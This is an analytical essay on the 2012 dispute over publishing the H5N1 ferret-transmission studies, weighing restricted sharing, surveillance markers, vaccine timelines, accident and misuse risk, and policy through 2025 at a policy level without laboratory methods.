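John Holdren, President Obama's science adviser, told a critic in Congress that the government had not needed such a system until then because the board had never before advised against publishing part of a paper. That was true, but in 2007 the board had recommended that the government develop ways to communicate sensitive research, including restricted publication. According to Scientific American, this advice was largely ignored because scientists resisted cumbersome new procedures.

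A government can easily put off paying for a channel, and it will never build one if it considers only the current paper. Suppose a channel takes two years and $5 million to build and then costs $1 million a year to run. If a dispute over a paper lasts only six months, a channel started on the first day will be ready 18 months too late. But if a suitable paper appears every five years, the channel will handle two in its first ten years of operation, at $7.5 million each, which is little compared with the cost of developing a vaccine.

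The delay also harmed defenders. There was no channel for sharing the details only with approved laboratories, so the December advice kept them from public health laboratories as well as from attackers. With a working channel, approved laboratories could have received the details in January 2012, months before publication, and the journals could have had more time to decide whether to release them to everyone else.

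A channel would not have made the details safe. Tu points out that hundreds of scientists would have qualified, and asks whether such a system would have stopped Bruce Ivins, the government anthrax researcher whom the FBI identified as the sender of the 2001 anthrax letters. It probably would not have, since his job would have given him a legitimate reason to ask for the details. Leaks would also have been likely. If each of 300 recipients had a 1 per cent chance of leaking the details in a year, the chance of at least one leak in that year would be 95 per cent. A channel would therefore have been better at giving defenders a head start than at keeping the details secret permanently.

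In March 2012 the majority of the board asked the government to quickly build a channel for restricted sharing, because it expected more findings that only some people should see. The dissenters agreed that the need was critical. *Nature*'s editors, however, decided that in future they would not consider removing key details or limiting access to selected readers. In August 2026, *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* was still calling for such a channel, in the form of secure platforms with several levels of access. The 2025 paper on DNA screening did have one, because IBBIS had agreed to check applicants.

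### What the delay bought

*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May 2012, 134 days after the government announced the board's original advice. During that time the reviewers learned that the viruses were less lethal to ferrets than some had believed, and the researchers explained their purpose and safety measures more fully. The government also issued a policy that required federal agencies to check the projects they funded for research open to serious misuse. The NIH reviewed 785 projects on dangerous organisms and toxins and found ten that needed special attention, seven of them on influenza.

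The delay brought no new protection against the viruses. Neither the board nor the WHO group made publication wait for a vaccine or for better monitoring of H5N1, and a few months would not have been enough for either. Most of the effort went into deciding whether to publish, and any hostile reader could learn from the public argument which experiments worried the experts.

The research pause lasted about a year instead of the planned 60 days. It reduced the risk of an accident while governments reviewed their safety rules, but it also held up work that might have helped against a natural outbreak. Delaying a paper doesn't reduce the risk of an accident, because by the time a board reads the manuscript, the experiment has been done and the virus exists in the laboratory.

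### Oversight after 2012

The US government has since tried to intervene earlier, when agencies decide what to fund. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, describes the rules the health department adopted in February 2013 for experiments like Fouchier's. They required, among other things, that the virus could arise naturally and that the researchers expected to share their results broadly, so the department would not knowingly fund an H5N1 experiment whose results it might have to restrict. In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the White House paused funding for work likely to make influenza and two kinds of coronavirus more dangerous in mammals. Policies adopted in 2017 set out how officials should review such proposals, and a broader policy followed in May 2024. Epstein criticises the 2024 policy for dropping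 the rule against creating a pathogen that would be unlikely to cause a pandemic otherwise, and notes that, like the earlier policies, it covers only research the government funds. In May 2025 an executive order from President Trump told agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes pathogens more harmful or more transmissible, and gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy.

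## What the H5N1 dispute turned on: vaccines, surveillance and natural evolution

H5N1 was already changing in wild birds and poultry before Yoshihiro Kawaoka's and Ron Fouchier's groups began their experiments, and rules on funding could not stop that. Kawaoka and Fouchier argued for publishing because the virus might naturally become able to spread between people. They said health officials therefore needed to know which changes to look for, and developers of vaccines and drugs needed to test their products against the right kind of virus. Most critics accepted that natural evolution was a threat but doubted that publishing the details would help anyone respond to it.

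### Nature as a source of the threat

In *Restricted Data on Influenza H5N1 Virus Transmission* (2012), Fouchier, Herfst and Osterhaus called nature "the prime bioterrorist" because viruses that spread naturally from animals have killed many millions of people. Some experts had judged an H5N1 pandemic unlikely, partly because only three other subtypes of influenza were known to have caused pandemics. Fouchier and his co-authors thought such inconsistent advice was one reason countries did not always stamp out poultry outbreaks urgently.

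The two studies made it easier to believe that a transmissible H5N1 virus could evolve naturally. Butler, in *Caution Urged for Mutant H5N1 Avian Flu Work* (2012), reported that each of the changes in Fouchier's virus had already appeared in wild viruses, though not together. But laboratory work can show that such a virus is possible without showing how often one would arise. Lipsitch, Barclay and colleagues, in *Viral factors in influenza pandemic risk assessment* (2016), count four occasions in a hundred years when an animal influenza virus began to spread worldwide among people, although such viruses must infect people thousands of times a year. That suggests a yearly chance of about 4 per cent for all animal influenza viruses combined, but H5N1's share is unknown.

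A natural source changes the exposure calculation because people are at risk from the first day, whether or not the discoverer keeps quiet. In the earlier example of a slow vaccine, private work takes 1,800 days, and attackers know of the problem for an average of 288 of them. Publication brings protection in 1,200 days, but attackers know of the problem the whole time. If nature could produce the same virus, publishing removes 600 days of natural exposure and adds 912 days of exposure to attackers. Publishing is the better choice if a day of natural exposure is more than about one and a half times as dangerous as a day of exposure to attackers.

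That may well be true, but the result depends on the 600-day figure. If publication brought the vaccine forward by only 30 days, it would remove 30 days of natural exposure and add nearly 1,500 days of exposure to attackers, so nature would have to be about 50 times as dangerous per day as attackers for publication to reduce the total risk. Although secrecy does not slow natural evolution, publication protects against it only if somebody can use the details.

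### Could health officials use the details?

Anthony Fauci, Gary Nabel and Francis Collins worked for the National Institutes of Health, which had paid for the H5N1 studies. In a newspaper article quoted in Physics Today's *New York Times, Washington Post examine science's bird flu dilemma* (2012), they compared the genetic changes to fingerprints that could help scientists recognise a dangerous virus. They argued that finding it even a few months sooner would give critical time to slow or stop an outbreak.

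Finding such a marker requires collecting a sample from an infected bird, sequencing its genes and reporting the result. In *Biological Security*, his testimony to the US Senate, Inglesby (2012) counted 2,934 sequences of one key H5N1 gene submitted to a large database in eight years, or about one a day worldwide, out of millions of infections. Half of the Asian and African countries that had submitted any samples had sent ten or fewer. Butler adds that laboratories often sequenced viruses months or years after collection. Pigs can catch both bird and human influenza, so the two kinds could mix in them, but the main public database held partial sequences from just 24 H5N1 viruses found in pigs.

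CIDRAP News' *Experts debate aspects of H5N1 transmission studies* (2012) reports that Michael Osterholm, who sat on the board that reviewed the papers, compared using these data for surveillance to putting a new cover on a smoke alarm that has no batteries. He and Donald Henderson, who had led the eradication of smallpox, thought countries with H5N1 often lacked the commitment to act on what they found. Fouchier replied that many countries had more sequences, and more recent ones, than they put in the public database. He also thought a warning some weeks late might be better than none.

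A late warning is better only if it changes what somebody does. Inglesby, a physician who directed a biosecurity centre at the University of Pittsburgh's medical centre, pointed out that the standard advice was already to cull every infected flock, whatever genetic changes the virus carried. Fouchier wanted the markers to trigger more aggressive control. They could also help a country with too little money decide which outbreak to deal with first. But the virus was endemic in poultry in several countries, and the United Nations' food agency estimated that eliminating it there would take at least a decade with the resources available.

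The warning also works only if the virus changes in the way the papers describe. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, told Butler that there were "many, many, other ways" the virus could become transmissible, and worried that officials might relax if they did not see the published changes. *Evolution, safety, and highly pathogenic influenza viruses* (2012), which he co-wrote, warned that scientists can predict a virus's behaviour from its genes only imperfectly.

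Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply. The figures in this table are invented.

| Step | Patchy surveillance | Much better surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody samples and sequences the dangerous virus | 10% | 50% |
| The result arrives in time | 25% | 80% |
| The virus carries the published markers | 50% | 50% |
| Officials act on the warning and stop the virus | 50% | 50% |
| Natural pandemics prevented | 0.6% | 10% |

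If H5N1 has a 1 per cent chance each year of starting a pandemic naturally, publishing the details would reduce that chance by about 1 in 16,000 a year with patchy surveillance, or by 1 in 1,000 with much better surveillance. Publication would make people safer only if it raised the yearly chance of an attack or accident by less than this reduction.

The surveillance argument for publishing therefore gets stronger as laboratories improve, which is a reason to ask whether the details had to come out in 2012. Fauci, who supported the research, conceded that the immediate benefit would come "in a perfect world" and would be hard to achieve in practice. He favoured the pause in experiments and asked, "What's the rush?" Jeremy Farrar, who ran an Oxford research unit in Vietnam, hoped that the results would prompt governments to build better surveillance. That hope is a good reason to tell governments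 how easily the virus had changed, but they could decide to buy sequencing machines without a list of the changes.

### Would the details have brought vaccines sooner?

Fouchier and his co-authors argued that researchers tested vaccines, drugs and diagnostic kits on strains that might differ from the one that would cause a pandemic. Daniel Perez, a virologist at the University of Maryland, added that nobody yet knew whether the changes would affect how well existing vaccine stocks matched the virus. If they did, manufacturers would need a new starting strain. This was a sensible question, but a few laboratories would be enough to answer it. Osterholm and Henderson thought scientists should develop and test such vaccines without sharing the data beyond a small group.

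Kawaoka had already found that his own virus was vulnerable to the drug Tamiflu and a prototype H5N1 vaccine, according to Scientific American's *Mutant-Flu Paper Published*. His finding makes the virus less frightening, which helps the case for publishing. But it also weakens the claim that drug and vaccine developers needed the details, since they already had products that worked.

Inglesby argued that vaccine makers would not need them in a pandemic either. European regulators had approved four "mock-up" vaccines. A company does most of the testing on such a vaccine in advance, then inserts the actual strain, taken from patients, once a pandemic begins. A vaccine based on Fouchier's virus might be a poor match for the strain that eventually evolved naturally.

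The 2009 influenza pandemic shows how long the remaining stages can take. American laboratories identified the new virus in April, and the first Americans outside clinical trials received a vaccine nearly six months later, on 5 October. The autumn wave of infections peaked later that month. Donated vaccine did not begin to reach poorer countries until January 2010. Designing the vaccine did not cause the delay, because manufacturers used their ordinary process for seasonal influenza vaccine, and most of them grew the virus in hens' eggs.

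Speeding up vaccine production was expensive. In 2006 the American government gave five companies more than $1 billion to develop influenza vaccines grown in cells instead of eggs, and regulators approved the first for the American market in November 2012. Knowing the changes in a ferret-adapted virus would not have sped up production. A February 2012 editorial in *Nature*, which published Kawaoka's paper, called faster and larger production the most urgent priority and found "no serious immediate application in vaccine research" for the two studies. Inglesby quoted this passage to the Senate.

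The details could have helped in one limited way, by letting officials spot a dangerous virus in birds before it spread among people, so that manufacturers could prepare a starting strain in advance. In the 2009 pandemic, saving a month would have brought the first doses in early September, well before the peak. But an H5N1 vaccine normally needs two doses about three weeks apart, so the wait for the second dose would use up much of that month. The head start would also depend on surveillance, which was patchy.

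New drugs were even further off. Fauci and his co-authors hoped the research would reveal weaknesses that drugs could attack. The scientists Butler consulted agreed that it might eventually help with drugs and vaccines, but did not expect a significant immediate benefit. Delaying publication by a year or two does little harm when the benefit is many years away.

### Palese's comparison with the 1918 virus

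Peter Palese, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, thought past experience had already settled the matter. He had helped to reconstruct the 1918 influenza virus, and in October 2005 *Nature* and *Science* published the sequences of its remaining genes and findings on its effects in mice. American Scientist's *The Fear of the Known* reports that the US biosecurity board judged the benefits of publication far greater than the risks, although last-minute objections from officials nearly stopped it.

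Reason's *Can Censorship Stop Bioterrorism?* (2012) quotes Palese's account of what followed. New researchers began studying the virus and found that seasonal vaccines and drugs such as Tamiflu worked against it. Without publication, he wrote, people would still fear that somebody might recreate the virus and release it on "an unprotected world".

This is evidence that publishing can correct an exaggerated fear, as the tests of toxin H did later, but it is weaker evidence that everyone had to see the details. Terrence Tumpey, Palese and their colleagues had already reported in 2002 that existing drugs worked against viruses carrying some of the 1918 genes, three years before the last of the 1918 genes was published. The tests also required high-security laboratories, and restricted access could have included them. Palese can fairly reply that nobody would have known in advance which laboratories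 to include, since he credits researchers who were new to the virus.

Few people had any immunity to H5N1, whereas most had some immunity to strains related to the 1918 virus, because its descendants had circulated among people for much of the following century. Manufacturers also made a vaccine against related strains every year. Tests showed that drugs worked against the 1918 virus only after its details were published. If the drugs had failed, the details would already have been public, so it would have been safer to run the tests first, as Kawaoka did with his own virus.

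Palese's claim that the worst case was "no longer possible" goes too far. A vaccine that works in the laboratory protects only the people who receive it in time, and in 2009 most people in the world did not receive one in time.

### Could anyone have contained an outbreak?

Opponents of publication pointed to this shortage of doses. Inglesby told the Senate that existing stocks of H5N1 vaccine would cover only a small portion of the world's population, and that a strain as contagious as seasonal influenza would almost certainly escape control. People can pass influenza on before they have a fever, and the 2009 virus was already spreading around the world by the time doctors recognised it. In Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire*, board member Kenneth Berns gave a similar reason for the board's first vote, saying that doubts about vaccines and drugs made the risk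 of misuse more frightening than in any earlier case.

Inglesby also estimated how many people a failure might kill. Seasonal influenza infects a billion or more people a year. If an engineered strain spread as well and killed 60 per cent of them, the death rate among confirmed H5N1 patients, 600 million people would die. Palese and others thought the 60 per cent rate was much too high because it missed mild infections. But a hundredth of that rate would still mean 6 million deaths, so the argument for caution holds even if the rate is far too high.

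The vaccine shortage favoured secrecy only if publication would do more to cause a pandemic than to prevent one. A natural H5N1 pandemic would also have arrived before the vaccine, so the shortage was just as good a reason to take any measure that might prevent one.

### Who else could have made the virus?

Inglesby thought publishing would clearly lower the technical barriers, though he admitted nobody could predict who would take advantage. In a passage that Engel-Glatter quotes, Osterholm and David Relman argued that many scientists would find the work easier if they did not have to "surmise the steps of the investigators". Fouchier and Kawaoka both answered that enough information was already public for a virologist to do something similar.

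Others pointed to the skill the work required. Palese thought that repeating it would take trained experts and advanced facilities. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* quotes Fouchier as saying that terrorists had "much, much easier" opportunities. Ronald Bailey added in *Reason* that a pandemic would kill the attackers' own families and supporters, and that a cult willing to accept this would be unlikely to have a first-class laboratory.

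These replies are reasons to think an attack is unlikely in any given year, but they don't cover a lone scientist in a good laboratory, who has the skill and need not share anyone's political aims. The need for skill also protects people less as time passes. The computer security expert Bruce Schneier said in Scientific American's *A Crypto Expert's View on Scary Bird Flu Data*, "What is impossible today will be a Ph.D. thesis in 20 years". In the formula for what publication adds to an attacker's abilities, *p* rises each year for everyone who has kept a copy of the paper.

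Schneier did not conclude that the journals should have withheld the details, because he thought that somebody would eventually have filled the gaps and that hackers would have stolen the data anyway. If he was right, withholding could only have delayed the details getting out. A delay of a few years would have been useful if governments had used it to work on faster vaccines or better surveillance, but nobody in 2012 had linked a delay to either.

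A separate worry was that well-intentioned researchers could cause an accident. Inglesby expected more laboratories to repeat and extend the work once the methods were published. He cited the influenza of 1977, which many scientists trace to a laboratory. He also cited at least three incidents after the 2003 SARS outbreak in which researchers infected themselves, even though the disease was then receiving worldwide attention. In Harvard Magazine's *Marc Lipsitch warns against experimentation with modified H5N1 virus* (2013), Lipsitch likewise stresses that accidents happen even in laboratories with the strictest safety rules.

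If each additional laboratory had a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of starting a pandemic by accident, one laboratory would cancel the whole benefit of publishing under the patchy surveillance in the table. Under the better surveillance, it would take ten. This accident rate is invented and could be much too high or too low, but even rare accidents can outweigh a small benefit.

Fouchier argued that sharing the details could help prevent accidents. From published papers, his group had identified laboratories that were already working with H5N1 viruses only a few changes away from spreading through the air. Those laboratories might create a dangerous strain without realising it, so they needed to know what to avoid. This is one of the best reasons anyone gave for sharing the details, but it supports telling those laboratories rather than everyone, and Fouchier knew which laboratories they were.

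### Would a general warning have been enough?

The critics proposed publishing the conclusion without the details. Ilaria Capua, an Italian specialist in animal influenza, called the warning from Fouchier's study "the real, and most important message". She wanted donors to spend more on controlling H5N1 in poultry, so that the virus had fewer chances to adapt. Other scientists told Butler that the warning should make governments rethink vaccines that arrived six months into a pandemic. Osterholm and Henderson wanted vaccines that worked against many strains. Perez replied that such a vaccine was nowhere near ready and that it would be better to press countries to clear H5N1 from their poultry, but this did not require publishing the details either.

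A general warning would have served these purposes nearly as well as the full papers, though it would have been less convincing to sceptics. Several respected virologists had believed that H5N1 could never spread through the air between mammals, and specialists who hold that view will want to see the evidence. But the biosecurity board, the journals' reviewers and the World Health Organization's group had all read the full papers and could have vouched for the result.

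A general warning would have been least useful to the people who monitor the virus. Fouchier's list of those who needed the details included the health services of about 16 countries and territories where H5N1 had recently appeared, reference laboratories, and companies developing vaccines, drugs and tests. Kawaoka feared a "huge administrative burden" if every researcher had to apply separately, according to a *Nature* press release that the University of Wisconsin-Madison reproduced. Because there was no channel for restricted access, both men could reasonably say that the details had to go either to everyone or not to these laboratories at all.

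### How the markers have performed

In 2014 Davis, Chen and colleagues at the CDC described two cases in which health officials used markers from this kind of research. Their paper, *Use of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza A(H5N1) Gain-Of-Function Studies*, explains that the agency had compiled more than 15 years of published results into an inventory of genetic changes, including those in the two disputed papers.

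The first example is from 2013, when human infections with H5N1 rose abruptly in Cambodia. Researchers searching a public database noticed that viruses from several patients carried changes that laboratory studies had linked to spread in ferrets. The CDC sent three specialists, who found that the changes were absent from the poultry viruses, had probably arisen inside the patients, and had not passed from person to person. Health agencies also prepared a candidate vaccine virus, the starting strain from which manufacturers grow vaccine, but nobody manufactured a stockpile from it. Davis and colleagues estimate that having such a strain ready saves at least a month.

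The same year, another bird influenza, H7N9, began to infect people in China. Within hours of its gene sequences being released, the CDC and others used the inventory to identify several worrying markers. This was far faster than critics in 2012 had expected surveillance to be. It also showed that markers found in H5N1 could help with a different virus, a benefit neither side had emphasized.

These cases are good evidence that officials used the details. The Cambodian case also gives some support to open publication, since researchers noticed the changes by searching public data. But neither virus caused a pandemic, so the cases are poor evidence that the markers predict one. Infections were already rising in Cambodia, so officials would probably have investigated without the markers, though perhaps less urgently. Davis and colleagues had reason to present such research favourably, because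 they worked for an agency that carries it out and wrote while the government was pausing funds for some of it.

Lipsitch and colleagues, including Sander Herfst, the first author of Fouchier's disputed paper, gave a more cautious assessment two years later, so it did not come only from critics. They reported that nobody had ever detected a close precursor of a pandemic influenza virus in an animal or person before the pandemic began. Three traits that changed in the ferret experiments had also been present, to some degree, in the earliest viruses from past pandemics, which suggests that the experiments had identified relevant traits. But some viruses start to spread among people before they have fully adapted, so officials who wait for a complete set of markers may act too late.

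They also doubted that anyone could soon measure how well the markers predict pandemics, which come only every few decades. Even perfect knowledge of a virus might only separate a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent from one below 0.01 per cent. If officials acted whenever the risk was 0.1 per cent, the virus would cause no pandemic that year 999 times out of 1,000. Acting can still be worthwhile if it is cheap. If a pandemic would cost $1 trillion, a 0.1 per cent yearly risk is an expected loss of $1 billion a year, which would justify making a candidate vaccine virus but perhaps not enough vaccine for a whole country.

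### H5N1 in cattle

H5N1 has since spread across most of the world in wild birds and infected many kinds of mammal, which further supports Fouchier and Kawaoka's first premise. The review *H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2025) reports 121 outbreaks in poultry and 166 in wild birds and mammals in about five months from October 2024. It also gives the World Health Organization's count of 963 human cases and 465 deaths from 2003 to 2024, without sustained spread between people. This evidence shows that H5N1 can adapt to new mammals, but not yet that it can cause a human pandemic.

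In March 2024 the US Department of Agriculture confirmed H5N1 in dairy cattle, after farmers had noticed their cows eating less and giving less milk. Later genetic analysis suggested that the virus had been in cattle since around the end of 2023. Surveillance in one of the world's richest countries had missed it for months, much as Osterholm and Capua would have expected. The disputed studies concerned spread through the air, but the virus seems to have spread between cows mainly through milk and milking equipment. Lipsitch was right to warn against looking only for the published changes.

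Markers did help after the outbreak came to light. A Texas dairy worker caught a virus with a change linked to adaptation in mammals. The CDC recognised the change at once and judged that the risk to the public remained low, because earlier patients had carried it without infecting others. Scientists had known of this marker for years before 2012, so the case is little help in judging the two disputed papers. By early 2025, about 70 people in the United States had tested positive and one had died, and officials had found no spread from person to person.

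In December 2024, the Department of Agriculture ordered national milk testing to find infected herds. The test detects the virus itself, so it doesn't depend on knowing which mutations are dangerous. Earlier and wider testing would probably have helped more in this outbreak than a longer list of dangerous mutations.

### Vaccine stocks since 2024

The claim that the details would speed up vaccines has gained little support. The candidate vaccine virus for Cambodia shows that a marker can give a head start of about a month, but production remains the slow stage. After the cattle outbreak, the American government arranged to have about 10 million finished doses of H5 vaccine by early 2025, which would protect 5 million people at two doses each, or about 1.5 per cent of the population.

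Vaccines made from messenger RNA (mRNA), like the Moderna and Pfizer vaccines against COVID-19, could reduce the delay because manufacturers do not have to grow a virus. The US health department awarded Moderna $176 million in July 2024 and another $590 million in January 2025 to develop mRNA influenza vaccines, including one against H5. It cancelled the awards in May 2025, saying the technology remained under-tested, and in August it began to wind down 22 other mRNA projects worth nearly $500 million. Moderna's work lost most of its public money but continued, because CEPI, the vaccine coalition, later agreed to pay up to $54.3 million for a final-stage trial of the H5 vaccine.

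The cancellation strengthens the critics' point that a countermeasure might not arrive in time, which the long wait for COVID-19 vaccines had already supported. It also weakens the hope that a published warning will lead governments to invest, because the American government withdrew support for one of the faster ways to make a vaccine even though the danger from H5N1 was widely known by 2025.

### Fourteen years without known misuse

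No one is known to have used either paper to cause harm since 2012. Supporters of publication can fairly count this as evidence against the most alarming predictions. If the papers had added a 20 per cent chance of a release each year, the chance of 14 years without one would have been only 4 per cent.

But no serious critic's argument required the risk to be that high. If publication added a 0.5 per cent chance of a pandemic each year, there would still be a 93 per cent chance of 14 years without a pandemic caused by publication. The absence of one so far is therefore only weak evidence against a risk of that size. At 6 million deaths, the lowest toll calculated above, that risk would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year. The papers are still available, and the skill needed to use them is likely to keep falling.
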